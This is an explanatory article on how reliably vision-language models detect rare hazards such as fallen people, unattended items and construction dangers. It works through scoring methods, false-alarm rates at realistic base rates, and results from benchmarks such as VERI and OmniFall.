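# How reliably vision-language models recognise rare hazards such as a fallen person or an unattended item

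## What it means to ask a model to spot a rare hazard

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video along with text and produces text in response. A user can give it a photograph of a building site and ask in plain English whether anyone is in danger. Earlier camera systems needed a detector for each kind of object and a hand-written rule for each kind of danger, such as a minimum distance between a worker and an excavator. With a VLM, the user can write the rule as an ordinary sentence. This is a large part of the appeal, and developers now use VLMs to watch for hazards in homes, in stations, on building sites and on robots.

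The events that matter most in those places, such as a person lying hurt on the floor or a traveller leaving a bag behind, hardly ever happen in front of any one camera. Because these events are so rare, the model may have learned little about them. Harmless scenes are also so numerous that even a tiny error rate on them produces more false alarms than anyone can answer.

### From a picture to the word HAZARD

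Many open VLMs consist of three parts that run in sequence. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical. According to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its vision encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels on a side, called patches, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A small network called the merger then fuses neighbouring patch vectors, four at a time, and converts the result to the vector length that the language model uses. The third part is an ordinary large language model, which works on tokens (for text, these are words or pieces of words). The scene and the question form one sequence in this model because the fused image vectors go into its context like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.

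The number of these visual tokens limits how much detail gets through. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the count for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, and averaging shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 tokens. Each token therefore stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A person lying at the far end of a platform, 50 pixels long in the frame, gets roughly one token out of 256. (The encoder mixes information between patches before the averaging, so a token holds more than its own square. Small things still get little room.)

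The language model then produces its answer one token at a time, assigning at each step a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, turned those probabilities into a hazard score. The prompt asks whether the visible worker is close enough to an excavator to be at risk, and ends: "Answer with exactly one word: HAZARD or SAFE." Qwen's vocabulary splits HAZARD into three tokens (HA, Z, ARD) and keeps SAFE whole, so Zhou first multiplies the probabilities of the three pieces, each given the ones before it, and then compares the two complete words:

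P(HAZARD) = p(HAZARD) / [p(HAZARD) + p(SAFE)]

S = ln p(HAZARD) − ln p(SAFE)

Suppose the model gives HAZARD a probability of 0.70 and SAFE 0.20, with the last 0.10 spread over other words. Then P(HAZARD) is 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, and the score S is about 1.25. The answer is HAZARD whenever S is above zero, which is the same as P(HAZARD) above one half. An operator can change that threshold. Raising an alarm only when S exceeds 3, a P(HAZARD) of about 0.95, would give fewer false alarms and more misses. This isn't possible with a service that returns only text, because the operator doesn't see the score.

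The 0.78 measures the model's preference for one of two answer words under one particular phrasing of the question. Whether scenes that score 0.78 are dangerous 78% of the time depends on the model's calibration, which has to be measured separately. The set-up also has no third option, so the model gives one of the two words even when the picture does not contain the answer.

### Rare, unfamiliar and odd are different things

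A hazard's rarity in the world is how seldom it happens over a given time. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over the age of 90 in and around Cambridge for a year and recorded 265 falls. Even these frail people, who averaged more than two falls each that year, fell only about once in every 200,000 minutes.

A hazard that is rare in practice can be common in training data. For example, the web has many clips of people falling. In *OmniFall*, a collection of annotated fall videos, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) caution that web clips over-represent spectacular falls, from heights or during sport, compared with the stumbles and trips that predominate in elderly care. A model trained on such clips has probably had many examples of skateboarders falling and few of older people on the floor at home. Developers'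 choices shift the balance further. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) reports sampling prominent entities, such as animals, landmarks and household objects, more heavily than obscure ones for the newer Qwen3-VL. For image captions, the team looked for thinly covered regions of the data and added examples there. An outsider can't tell which of these treatments, if either, was applied to pictures of injured people.

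Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the data used to train the model or set its thresholds. Establishing this requires access to both sets of data. Schneider and colleagues have both for the small video classifiers they trained themselves, where OOD means that the test dataset was absent from training. A VLM's training data is usually unavailable. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives quantities (about a trillion tokens in each of the two largest training stages) and kinds of material (web images with captions, documents, some video), but no inventory that would let anyone check whether a test photograph was included.

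This uncertainty can mislead in either direction. A strange-looking benchmark picture may have been in the training set, which would inflate the model's score, while a dull corridor filmed from the ceiling through a dirty lens may be unlike anything in it. The accident videos in OmniFall come from an older public set of web clips, and nobody outside the companies can rule out that a web-trained VLM was trained on them. An operator does have both this month's footage and the footage used to set the alarm threshold, and can check whether they differ. That is narrower than knowing whether the model has seen similar images, but still useful.

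An anomaly is something that breaks the expectations of a scene, whether or not it is dangerous. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) treats anomaly and hazard as separate yes-or-no questions. It follows the US workplace-safety agency OSHA in defining a hazard as a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction. In the paper's example, a first responder mistakes someone's red costume for blood and so looks away from a real danger nearby. The costume is an anomaly but harmless. A worker inside an excavator's swing zone could be killed, yet this is an everyday sight on a building site, so it is a hazard but not an anomaly.

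A man lying on his kitchen floor might meet all four criteria. The sight is rare in that kitchen and probably uncommon in the training data, it is OOD if the threshold came from hospital footage, and it looks out of place. Judging by the image alone, a suitcase beside a station pillar meets none of them.

### Why a fallen person and a forgotten bag are hard

The labels in OmniFall show why falls are hard to recognise. "Fallen" means on the ground or a mattress after a fall, while "lying" means resting in a lying position after getting into it on purpose. Neither definition mentions what the body looks like, so two people in the same posture on the same carpet can have different labels because of what happened earlier. A yoga mat suggests that the person lay down on purpose, and an arm trapped under the chest suggests a fall. These are only hints, because people also lie down on purpose in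 unlikely places, such as on a kitchen floor to ease a bad back.

Video can show that a person fell only if it includes the descent. Schneider and colleagues gave their VLMs two-second clips, so a clip from the middle of a long stretch on the ground can show a motionless person and no fall. Deployed systems can miss the descent too, because they sample video. If a camera sends ten seconds of video every minute, a fall that takes one second has about one chance in six of appearing in a clip. After that, the system receives one clip a minute of the person on the ground, for as long as they stay down. Recognising a fall is therefore a separate task from recognising a person who has already fallen, and often only the second is possible.

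"Unattended" is even harder to find in a frame, because it describes a relation between an item, its owner and a stretch of time. A suitcase by a pillar looks the same whether its owner is buying coffee ten metres away or left on the last train. A video system has to link the suitcase to the person who put it down, follow that person through a crowd and perhaps across several cameras, register the departure and time the absence. Somebody also has to decide how far away the owner must be, and for how long, before the suitcase counts as unattended. Two stations with different rules could label the same footage differently. On a strict reading, the suitcase itself isn't a hazard, since any danger is hidden inside it. The system can at best report that the suitcase is unattended, and a person has to judge the risk.

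### What a miss costs

A fallen person counts as a hazard in the strict sense because staying on the floor can itself cause harm. Clinicians speak of a "long lie", usually meaning more than an hour on the floor unable to get up, though the studies in the scoping review *Concept of the term long lie* use cut-offs from 15 minutes to seven hours. The typical diagnoses are dehydration, hypothermia, infections such as pneumonia, and skin damage. A second scoping review, *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*, reports that most of these patients have only trivial injuries from the fall itself.

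In the Cambridge group, 66 of the 110 people fell during the year. Of those 66, 53 were unable to get up without help after at least one fall, and 20 had a "long lie", meaning they lay on the floor for an hour or more. In 82% of the falls, the person was alone. Many had call alarms but did not use them in most of the falls that led to a long lie. An automatic system could call for help in such cases. Twelve of the 20 people who had a long lie went into hospital because of a fall that year. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, the odds of this were about four times as high for the 20 as for the other fallers, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 12.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fleming and Brayne also point out that an injury can be the cause of a long lie as well as its result.

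In *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (1996), a study of 367 people whom San Francisco paramedics found over twelve weeks, mortality was 67% among those who had been helpless for an estimated 72 hours or more and 12% among those helpless for under an hour. The gap can't be attributed to delay alone, because the study covers every cause of helplessness and the sickest people may also be the least able to raise an alarm. A British study protocol, *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), calls the published evidence on harm "sparse and outdated" and the link with mortality inconclusive. It estimates that about one in five older people who fall lie for over an hour, whereas the review of therapies gives one in eight. The case for finding people quickly is still strong, but nobody has measured well how much harm each hour of delay causes.

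### Two kinds of error and how to count them

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real hazards that a model reports, and specificity is the share of harmless scenes that it does not flag. Neither is much use without the other. In Zhou's experiment, one of the two models, InternVL3.5-8B, answered HAZARD to all 710 test images, half of which showed a worker at a safe distance. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity was zero.

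Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which is what the person answering them experiences. F1 combines precision and sensitivity as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), and is high only when both are high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless scene, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A model can rank scenes well and still give many wrong answers if its threshold is badly set.

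Precision and F1 depend on how common hazards are in the test, so results from balanced test sets are misleading for rare hazards. On 100 falls and 100 harmless clips, a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises 90 true alarms and one false one, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94.

If the same model monitors twenty cameras that each send one clip a minute, it processes 28,800 clips a day, or 864,000 in a 30-day month. If only one clip that month shows a real fall, the model has a 90% chance of catching it but raises an average of 288 false alarms a day.

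| Specificity | False alarms a day | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 288 | 8,640 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 864 | 1 in 960 |
| 99.99% | 2.9 | 86 | 1 in 97 |
| 99.997% | 0.9 | 26 | 1 in 30 |

Getting below one false alarm a day requires a specificity above 99.996%, or less than one error in 28,800 harmless clips. Detecting every fall would barely raise precision. AUROC is also of little help, because it averages over all possible thresholds and only a small range of the strictest ones would be tolerable in use.

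Estimates of how many false alarms people will tolerate are partly guesswork. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, assert that a household will switch off a device that interrupts it twice a day. This sounds right, but they offer no measurements to support it. False alarms were already a problem before VLMs. They cite an earlier test of thirteen fall-detection algorithms for wearable motion sensors. The algorithms caught 57% of 29 real falls on average and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

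The example is deliberately simple, and real systems have ways to reduce the errors. A person who stays on the floor for an hour appears in 60 clips, so the model has 60 chances to detect them. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms from 288 a day to about three if errors were independent, but they mostly aren't. A coat on a chair that looks like a slumped body at 14:05 still looks like one at 14:06, and a model that mistakes a fallen woman for a sleeping one may likewise keep doing so all afternoon. In theory, querying the model less often works better. The prototype that Junca and Junca tested sends a clip to the model only when sound and movement cross a threshold, which in ordinary living happened about five times an hour, compared with 60 clips an hour in the example. Twenty such cameras at 99% specificity would raise about 25 false alarms a day. However, the filter also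 misses some events. Junca and Junca did not measure how many, but they say a quiet, slow collapse in an already busy room does not trigger it.

Showing that a system's false-alarm rate is low enough also takes many test clips. Zhou's test contains 355 harmless scenes with a worker in view, a respectable size for a controlled experiment. If a model made no mistakes on them, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.8%. At that rate, the twenty cameras could still produce about 240 false alarms a day. Showing that there would be fewer than one a day takes about 86,000 harmless clips with no false alarms. The cameras would collect that many in three days, but successive minutes of the same empty hall are nearly the same clip, so a valid test would have to run for much longer.

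## Still-image tests of danger recognition

The simplest way to test a model on hazards is to show it one picture and ask whether the scene is dangerous. This test is easy to run on many models at once. If the pictures are well chosen, it can also distinguish a model that assesses the whole scene from one that calls a scene dangerous whenever it contains something alarming.

### VERI: emergencies and their harmless doubles

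Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, built VERI (Visual Emergency Recognition Dataset), a set of 200 generated images in 100 pairs. Each pair matches an emergency with a harmless scene that looks similar, such as a person who needs CPR and a class practising CPR on a mannequin. The pairs cover medical emergencies (33), accidents and unsafe behaviour (35), and natural disasters (32). Two researchers and an independent annotator reworked each picture until all three agreed that the emergency clearly called for help and the similar scene clearly did not. The model has to classify the situation in each picture as dangerous or safe. A model that labels any picture of a body on the ground as dangerous will get one of the two CPR pictures wrong.

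Choi and colleagues ran the test on 17 models. Each model recognised between 70 and 100 of the 100 emergencies, but also called between 31 and 96 of the 100 harmless scenes dangerous. Across all 17, the models recognised 92% of the emergencies and called 61% of the harmless scenes dangerous. The final version of the paper, published as *Better Safe Than Sorry?* at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, lists each model's false alarms in its supplement. The table below shows 11 of the models, with their size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) where the developer has published it.

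| Model | Parameters (billions) | Emergencies recognised, of 100 | Harmless scenes called dangerous, of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 88 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 | 89 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 90 | 48 |
| InternVL3 | 2 | 95 | 55 |
| InternVL3 | 8 | 80 | 31 |
| InternVL3 | 14 | 96 | 50 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 4 | 70 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 98 | 54 |
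| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not published | 97 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not published | 91 | 66 |

(The article's text gives lower false-alarm rates for the three commercial models, such as 38% for GPT-4o, but its own precision and recall figures imply the counts in the table.)

The models' F1 scores range from 0.66 to 0.78. A program that answers "dangerous" to every picture has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.5 on this test, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Phi-3.5-vision scores slightly below that, and InternVL3-14B, the best model by F1, scores only 0.11 above it. InternVL3-8B has the highest accuracy, with 149 of the 200 images right.

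Two models recognised a much smaller share of VERI's medical emergencies than of its accidents and disasters, which the overall totals don't show. Medical emergencies are the category closest to a fallen person, and include cardiac arrest, seizures and unconsciousness. Choi and colleagues publish an F1 score for each category instead of counts, but for these two models only one set of whole numbers fits those scores and the totals. InternVL3-8B, the model with the fewest false alarms, recognised 64 of the 67 accidents and disasters but only 16 of the 33 medical emergencies. Phi-3.5-vision recognised 60 of the 67 and 10 of the 33.

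### Misreading the picture or misjudging the danger

Choi and colleagues sorted the false alarms into two categories. In a visual misinterpretation, the model misidentifies something in the image, for example by taking a mannequin for a person or stage make-up for a wound. In a contextual overinterpretation, it identifies the contents correctly but exaggerates the danger. Contextual overinterpretation accounted for 88% to 98% of false alarms, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Next flagged an image of a farmer harvesting carrots on the grounds that the soil might collapse and bury him, and one of a magician with a playing card in his mouth on the grounds that the card could be sharp.

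This sorting, which implies that the models see well enough but judge badly, is shaky. All 17 models called the same seven harmless scenes dangerous, among them a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen, a flood on a poster and a person covered in ketchup. Choi and colleagues attribute most of these seven to visual errors, yet they record no visual errors among the natural disasters, where the filmed storm and the printed flood would seem to belong. A model that overlooks the edge of a cinema screen has arguably both misperceived the scene and misjudged it. The supplement also prints, under the card trick, an explanation from InternVL3-8B about colliding bumper cars. Either that explanation belongs to another picture or the model badly misperceived this one. A model's written explanation also may not reflect what led to its answer, so the 88–98% is weaker evidence about causes than it looks.

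Larger models did not reliably raise fewer false alarms. The count fell with each increase in size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, but in the InternVL3 family the middle model had the fewest. Mistral's Pixtral raised 47 false alarms at 12 billion parameters and 57 at 124 billion. But the models' advice improved with size. Choi and colleagues asked each model what to do about the emergencies it had recognised, and had GPT-4o grade the replies from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-VL's average grade rose from 0.46 for the smallest version to 0.70 for the largest.

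A stricter instruction reduced over-warning in four of the models but made them miss more emergencies. Choi and colleagues told these models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk that required action. Precision went up and recall went down in all four.

Choi and colleagues also varied the alarm threshold for three models and concluded that false alarms remain the dominant error even at the best setting. Their figures for InternVL3-8B contradict this, since a precision of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.63 on 100 pairs mean about 18 false alarms and 37 missed emergencies. A stricter threshold can therefore reduce false alarms, but only by missing many emergencies, because the model's scores do not separate dangerous scenes from safe ones well (the AUROC is about 0.73). For Qwen2.5-VL-72B the AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. This seems inconsistent with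 the main test, in which the same model classified 142 of the 200 images correctly, so the probabilities probably came from a different set-up.

Generated pictures might also confuse models in ways that photographs do not. To check, Choi and colleagues searched the web for real photographs that matched their scenarios, and found 25 pairs. The four models they tested on these pairs recognised 88% to 100% of the emergencies, but also called 11 to 19 of the 25 harmless photographs dangerous. Image generation alone therefore does not explain the over-warning. However, only one of the 25 pairs shows a medical emergency, so there is almost no evidence from real photographs on people who have collapsed.

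### Asking about danger and oddity separately

Models may raise these false alarms because they treat anything odd as dangerous. Indukuri and colleagues tried to test this by asking about anomalies and hazards separately. They generated 610 images from descriptions of existing pictures of building sites, natural disasters, weapons and other subjects, and labelled each image for whether it contained an anomaly and whether it contained a hazard. The set has 213 ordinary safe scenes, 113 that are odd but harmless, 111 that are dangerous but not odd, and 173 that are both odd and dangerous. For the tests, they drew equal numbers from each class.

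Suppose annotators give the code 10 to a picture of a man with ketchup all over his shirt, because the mess is anomalous but harmless. A model that mistakes the ketchup for blood will probably answer 11, which gets the anomaly bit right but the hazard bit wrong. The Hamming loss, which is the share of bits that are wrong, is then 0.5. A model that answers 00 misses the anomaly and also gets 0.5, although a simple danger-or-safe test would count its answer as correct. The answer 01 gets both bits wrong, for a loss of 1.

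Indukuri and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4.1, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and three from Mistral. Every prompt defined "hazard" and "anomaly". One version added only brief instructions, another added four solved examples (one from each class), and the third told the model to look for hazards, then for anomalies, before giving its code. The ranges across the six models were as follows.

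| Prompt | Hazard sensitivity | Hazard precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | 0.96–0.99 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Brief instructions | 0.89–0.95 | 0.60–0.77 |
| Four examples | 0.79–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Step-by-step prompting found nearly every hazard but raised many false alarms. Prompting with examples raised fewer but missed more hazards. For Gemini 3 Flash, switching from steps to examples cut false alarms from about 36 to about 19 per 100 non-hazardous scenes and increased misses from 4 to 12 per 100 hazards. This is an improvement if the two errors are equally serious, but missing a fallen person is worse than a false alarm because it can leave them on the floor for hours.

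Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest Hamming loss, 0.23, when given examples. Its precision and sensitivity imply that about 16% of its hazard bits and 31% of its anomaly bits were wrong, so at least three images in ten had a faulty code. Anomalies were harder than hazards for every model. The best F1 for anomalies was 0.74, and answering "anomalous" every time would have given 0.67. The annotators, who were not safety experts, also agreed less often about anomalies than about hazards. They dropped the images they could not agree on.

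Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. Their tables don't establish this, because they group unusual but harmless scenes with ordinary safe ones. A direct test would compare how often the models wrongly flag each kind as hazardous.

They also tested whether the models struggle with seeing or with judging by replacing each image with a paragraph of description. If seeing were the weak point, a good description should have raised the scores, but they tended to be slightly lower. This fits the view that judgement is the problem, but the descriptions may have left out the decisive detail, since Gemini 3 Flash wrote them without knowing what the task would be.

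Indukuri and colleagues also ran their prompts on VERI, counting 10 as safe and 11 as dangerous. Their prompt with brief instructions was significantly more accurate than VERI's original question (p = 0.0022). The prompt with four examples had given the best hazard precision on their own images but did poorly on VERI, especially with Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model. With most of the prompts, the models still marked too many safe scenes as dangerous, including the ketchup picture.

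Separate definitions reduced the over-warning but did not eliminate it, and it isn't clear that the separation is what helped. The new prompt also defined a hazard as something that would "realistically cause immediate physical harm", and it asked for a justification before the code. Either change could make a model less likely to call a scene dangerous. Isolating the effect of the separation would require giving the models the same definition of a hazard without the question about anomalies.

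### Homes and laboratories

Most pictures in these two datasets show something dramatic or at least conspicuous, whereas *Cross-Cultural Safety Judgments in Child Environments* (Anemeta and Rzepka, 2025) used pictures of ordinary rooms. Parents, school staff and the researchers photographed homes and schools in Japan and Poland, making sure to include things that could hurt a child, such as scissors, cables and small toys. Forty-eight people, answering in English, French, Japanese or Polish, looked at 16 of the photographs, named up to three dangers in each and rated them from 1 to 5. Five models from OpenAI and Google did the same task in the same languages.

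Anemeta and Rzepka grouped the answers by meaning and measured how similar the groups of human answers were to the groups of model answers, with 1 meaning identical. Averaged over all the photographs, the similarity was only 0.42 to 0.54, depending on the model and language. For scissors in one photograph, it was 0.997 for all five models, mostly because people and models both wrote the Polish word for scissors. People often named a danger of the room as a whole, such as clutter, while the models listed objects one by one, including a pillow and the wheels of a toy.

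The models did not always rate danger higher than people did. In the same photograph, Polish speakers gave the extension cord an average danger of 4.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its group of cables and cords 2.67. In Japanese, however, the models recommended warning or supervising the child about twice as often as people did (17.6% of suggestions against 8.3%). The human answers are opinions rather than a verified list of dangers, so none of these figures is a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. A model that differs from the human answers may be wrong or may have identified something that people overlooked.

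On *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) detected an average of 39.5% of hazards from images alone, and the best closed model detected 52.5%. Models detected fire hazards and unsanitary conditions relatively easily but struggled with misused appliances and threats to property. When the models also received metadata about the scene, average detection improved by 22.1% for the best open-weight model and 40.0% for the best closed one, which suggests that visual perception was the main limitation. Larger models also did better. Choi and colleagues found the opposite on both points. The most likely reason is that they reworked every emergency in VERI until it was plain to see, whereas a misused appliance can be a small detail in a crowded kitchen.

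*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes both missed hazards and unnecessary warnings. A model asked whether it is safe to heat a meal may overlook metal cutlery on the plate, or it may object to any microwave regardless of what is inside. The researchers edited photographs of real rooms to produce 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones, many in matched pairs, and trained two small models to draw boxes around the relevant objects before judging the risk. Compared with the untrained versions, correct identification of the risk rose by 30.58% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 41.7% for the 8-billion one, while unnecessary warnings fell by 7.35% and 19.48%. Training reduced both types of error, which VERI's cautious instruction did not do.

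There are fewer results for newer models. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) compares two commercial models from late 2025, GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on a sample of 394 generated images of laboratories. The researchers generated each image from a written scene description with a hazard label, and wanted a model to check that the image, description and label matched. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human annotators 63.2% of the time, and GPT-5.2-Pro agreed less often. GPT-5.2-Pro called a laboratory hazardous merely because it contained a container for biohazardous waste, although the danger lies in storing such waste improperly. Choi and colleagues found the same exaggeration in older models. Because the comparison was a side check on image quality, it shows that the error still occurs in a newer model but not how common it is.

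### Building sites

Construction benchmarks are larger, and some use real photographs. ConstructionSite-10K, which Chen and Zou introduced in 2024, contains about 10,000 annotated site images and yes-or-no questions about particular safety rules, such as whether workers wear the required protective equipment. According to *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), the GPT model that Chen and Zou tested had a recall of 76.4% and a precision of 20.4%, or about four false alarms for each violation it found.

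That precision is far lower than any in VERI, and much of the gap comes from the mix of cases. On a test split evenly between violations and compliant cases, a model with a recall of 76.4% would have a precision of at least 43%, even if it flagged every compliant case. Violations must therefore be a minority of the cases in ConstructionSite-10K, as they would be on most real sites. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites* also reports that two small open models, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, did substantially better than GPT. Both small models received one clearly worded rule at a time, in several phrasings, and the majority answer counted. The comparison covers a single rule, so it is weak grounds for preferring small models in general.

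Even a large collection of site photographs may contain few examples of the rarer dangers. The source data for *AVA-VLM* (2026), a system for monitoring building sites, include missing protective equipment, safety-harness violations, unprotected edges and workers too close to excavators. The study covers only protective equipment because the positive examples are spread very unevenly over these categories. This is understandable, since a handful of cases is too few to measure sensitivity. As a result, though, published scores tend to describe common violations such as a missing helmet, and rare hazards are tested least even though they are the hardest to learn.

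*SafeBuild-Bench* (2026) spreads its photographs more deliberately across 19 fine-grained categories, including scenes without a hazard. Safety experts grouped the categories that inspectors could easily confuse, and the model has to choose the main hazard from similar alternatives. This tests whether a model can name a danger precisely. A model that does this well could still raise too many alarms on ordinary pictures, because choosing between similar hazards is a different task from deciding whether to raise an alarm.

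### From test pictures to a camera feed

VERI's 100 harmless scenes are enough to show that over-warning exists, but not to rank models with similar scores. GPT-4o's 54 false alarms, for example, have a 95% margin of error of about ten. The scenes are also deliberately deceptive, whereas a home camera mostly records empty rooms and people sitting down, which VERI has no pictures chosen to represent. Suppose that one clip in 500 is as deceptive as VERI's harmless scenes, and that a model raises false alarms on those clips at GPT-4o's rate and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its specificity in that home would be about 99.9%, compared with 46% on VERI, but the twenty cameras in the earlier example would still raise about 31 false alarms a day. The one-in-500 figure is invented, and a real one would require counting look-alikes in actual footage.

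The picture sets also differ from the events in question. In *TSHA* (2026), a large benchmark of home hazards, the most common entry under slips, trips and falls is clutter or a low obstacle on the floor, with 2,079 occurrences. A model that recognises this cause of falls may still not recognise a person who has fallen. The benchmark includes generated images, but crude generation errors are unlikely to explain the results on such a set, because people checked the images for physical plausibility and about 98.5% passed.

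Still images also don't show what happened before or after, and benchmark builders tend to remove the cases where this matters. The laboratory study discarded ten scenarios because the hazard depended on earlier events or on something not visible, so nobody could reliably infer it from a single image. The same problem arises with a person on the floor who may have lain down on purpose, or a suitcase whose owner may be coming back. If such an image stays in a benchmark, its label has to come from information the model never receives, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of poor perception or judgement.

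## Video tests of fallen people

Video can show how a person ended up on the floor, so it should be a fairer test than still images of whether VLMs recognise someone who has fallen. Schneider and colleagues built OmniFall for this purpose from three kinds of footage. Eight older datasets contain about 14 hours of video of 101 healthy volunteers acting out falls. The video generator Wan 2.2 produced 12,000 five-second clips from prompts that varied the person's age and build, the surroundings, the cause of the fall and the camera position. The remaining 818 videos show real accidents from the web, chosen because the fall is clearly visible. Ten annotators labelled all the footage with the same 16 classes, because the older datasets had incompatible labels.

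### Why falling and having fallen are separate classes

Most classes pair a movement with the state that follows it, such as "sit down" with "sitting", "lie down" with "lying" and "fall" with "fallen". The fallen state begins once the body has lost its momentum. Medical professionals told Schneider and colleagues that separating "fall" from "fallen" was essential for catching long lies, in which a person remains on the floor long after falling. With separate labels, a system that misses the fall can still report the long lie.

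The distinction is older than VLMs. Solbach and Tsotsos (2017), in *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly*, built a system to find people who had already fallen. It located the body's joints with a neural network, used a stereo camera to place them in three dimensions, and compared them with the plane of the floor. This kind of geometry can detect a person long after they reach the floor, but it can't by itself tell whether they fell or lay down to stretch.

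### Results on genuine accidents

Schneider and colleagues tested two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, zero-shot, meaning without any training for the task. Each model received 16 frames covering two seconds and had to choose one of the 16 labels. For comparison, they trained VideoMAE, a video classifier with 87 million parameters and no language ability, on different parts of OmniFall. The table gives the results on the accident videos, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

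| Model | Training for this task | F1, fall | F1, fallen | Fallen clips recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 67.8 | 29.2 | 20% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | none | 68.0 | 31.0 | 20% |
| VideoMAE | largest staged dataset (CMDFall) | 52.3 | 16.6 | 10% |
| VideoMAE | all staged data | 61.2 | 39.4 | 33% |
| VideoMAE | synthetic clips | 64.2 | 42.3 | 35% |
| VideoMAE | staged and synthetic | 65.6 | 41.0 | 33% |
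| VideoMAE | staged, synthetic and some accident videos | 76.0 | 53.6 | 57% |

The VLMs did about as well as the trained classifiers at recognising the fall itself, although only VideoMAE with accident videos in its training data reached an F1 above 70. The VLMs recognised 85% to 88% of the falls but also mislabelled about one in five of the other clips as falls. Those clips also come from accident videos and include people who are about to fall or have just fallen, so the false-alarm rate in a quiet living room could be much lower.

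Both VLMs missed four in every five clips of a fallen person. The published figures imply that about one clip in nine shows a fallen person, so a program that always answered "fallen" would have an F1 of about 20. The VLMs' F1 scores of 29 and 31 are not far above that.

A monitoring system could raise the alarm for either "falling" or "fallen", since a fallen person whom the model labels as falling still needs help. With the two classes combined, the F1 is 66 for Qwen3-VL and 70 for InternVL3.5. However, the sensitivities imply that roughly half or more of the fallen clips would still raise no alarm.

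The results on staged footage were worse. In UP-Fall, a laboratory dataset, the two VLMs labelled 95% to 97% of the fallen people as "lying". InternVL3.5-8B recognised none of the fallen people in six of the seven staged test sets and 1.8% of them in the seventh. These missed falls are the opposite of the over-warning on still images. A care system that used these labels directly would record that a person was resting when they had fallen and could not get up.

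### How much depends on the wording

In the main test, the models received class names without definitions. In ordinary English, a woman on the floor after a fall is lying there, so "lying" is accurate, but the test counts it as an error. The choice of labels may therefore explain part of the failure.

An appendix to OmniFall supports this reading. Schneider and colleagues started with a minimal prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, changed one part at a time, and ran each version on the accident videos.

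| Change to the minimal prompt | Falls recognised | Other clips called a fall | Fallen clips recognised | F1, fallen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 85% | 24% | 14% | 21.6 |
| role of activity-recognition expert | 86% | 19% | 19% | 28.4 |
| role of fall-detection specialist | 93% | 35% | 36% | 43.9 |
| longer task instruction | 95% | 44% | 31% | 39.9 |
| short class definitions | 87% | 26% | 37% | 44.7 |
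| longer class definitions | 83% | 21% | 38% | 45.2 |

Defining the classes more than doubled the share of fallen people the model recognised, and the longer definitions did so without adding false fall alarms. Giving the model a specialist role raised the share almost as much but made it label many more clips as falls.

When the prompt includes definitions, the untrained VLM scores slightly higher on the fallen state than VideoMAE does after synthetic training (45 against 42). This weakens one of OmniFall's main conclusions, that recognising the fallen state requires task-specific training. The headline score of 29 comes from a prompt without definitions, which Schneider and colleagues chose because it gave the best average recall over all 16 classes. That criterion is reasonable for general activity recognition, but the operator of a fall alarm would use a different one.

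The longer definitions helped, but the model still missed 62% of the clips of fallen people. The best prompt would probably do slightly worse on new footage, because the prompts were compared on the test videos themselves.

### Trained detectors outside their own data

Small trained detectors have a different weakness. They can do very well on footage like their training data but badly on other footage. Schneider and colleagues trained VideoMAE on one staged dataset at a time. After training on Le2i, it had an F1 of 100 for falls on Le2i's own test clips but only 58.8 on the accident videos, and its sensitivity dropped from 100% to 57%. The version trained on OCCU, in which furniture partly hides the fallen person, dropped from an F1 of 94.1 to 14.5 and recognised only 1.5% of the fallen people in the accident videos.

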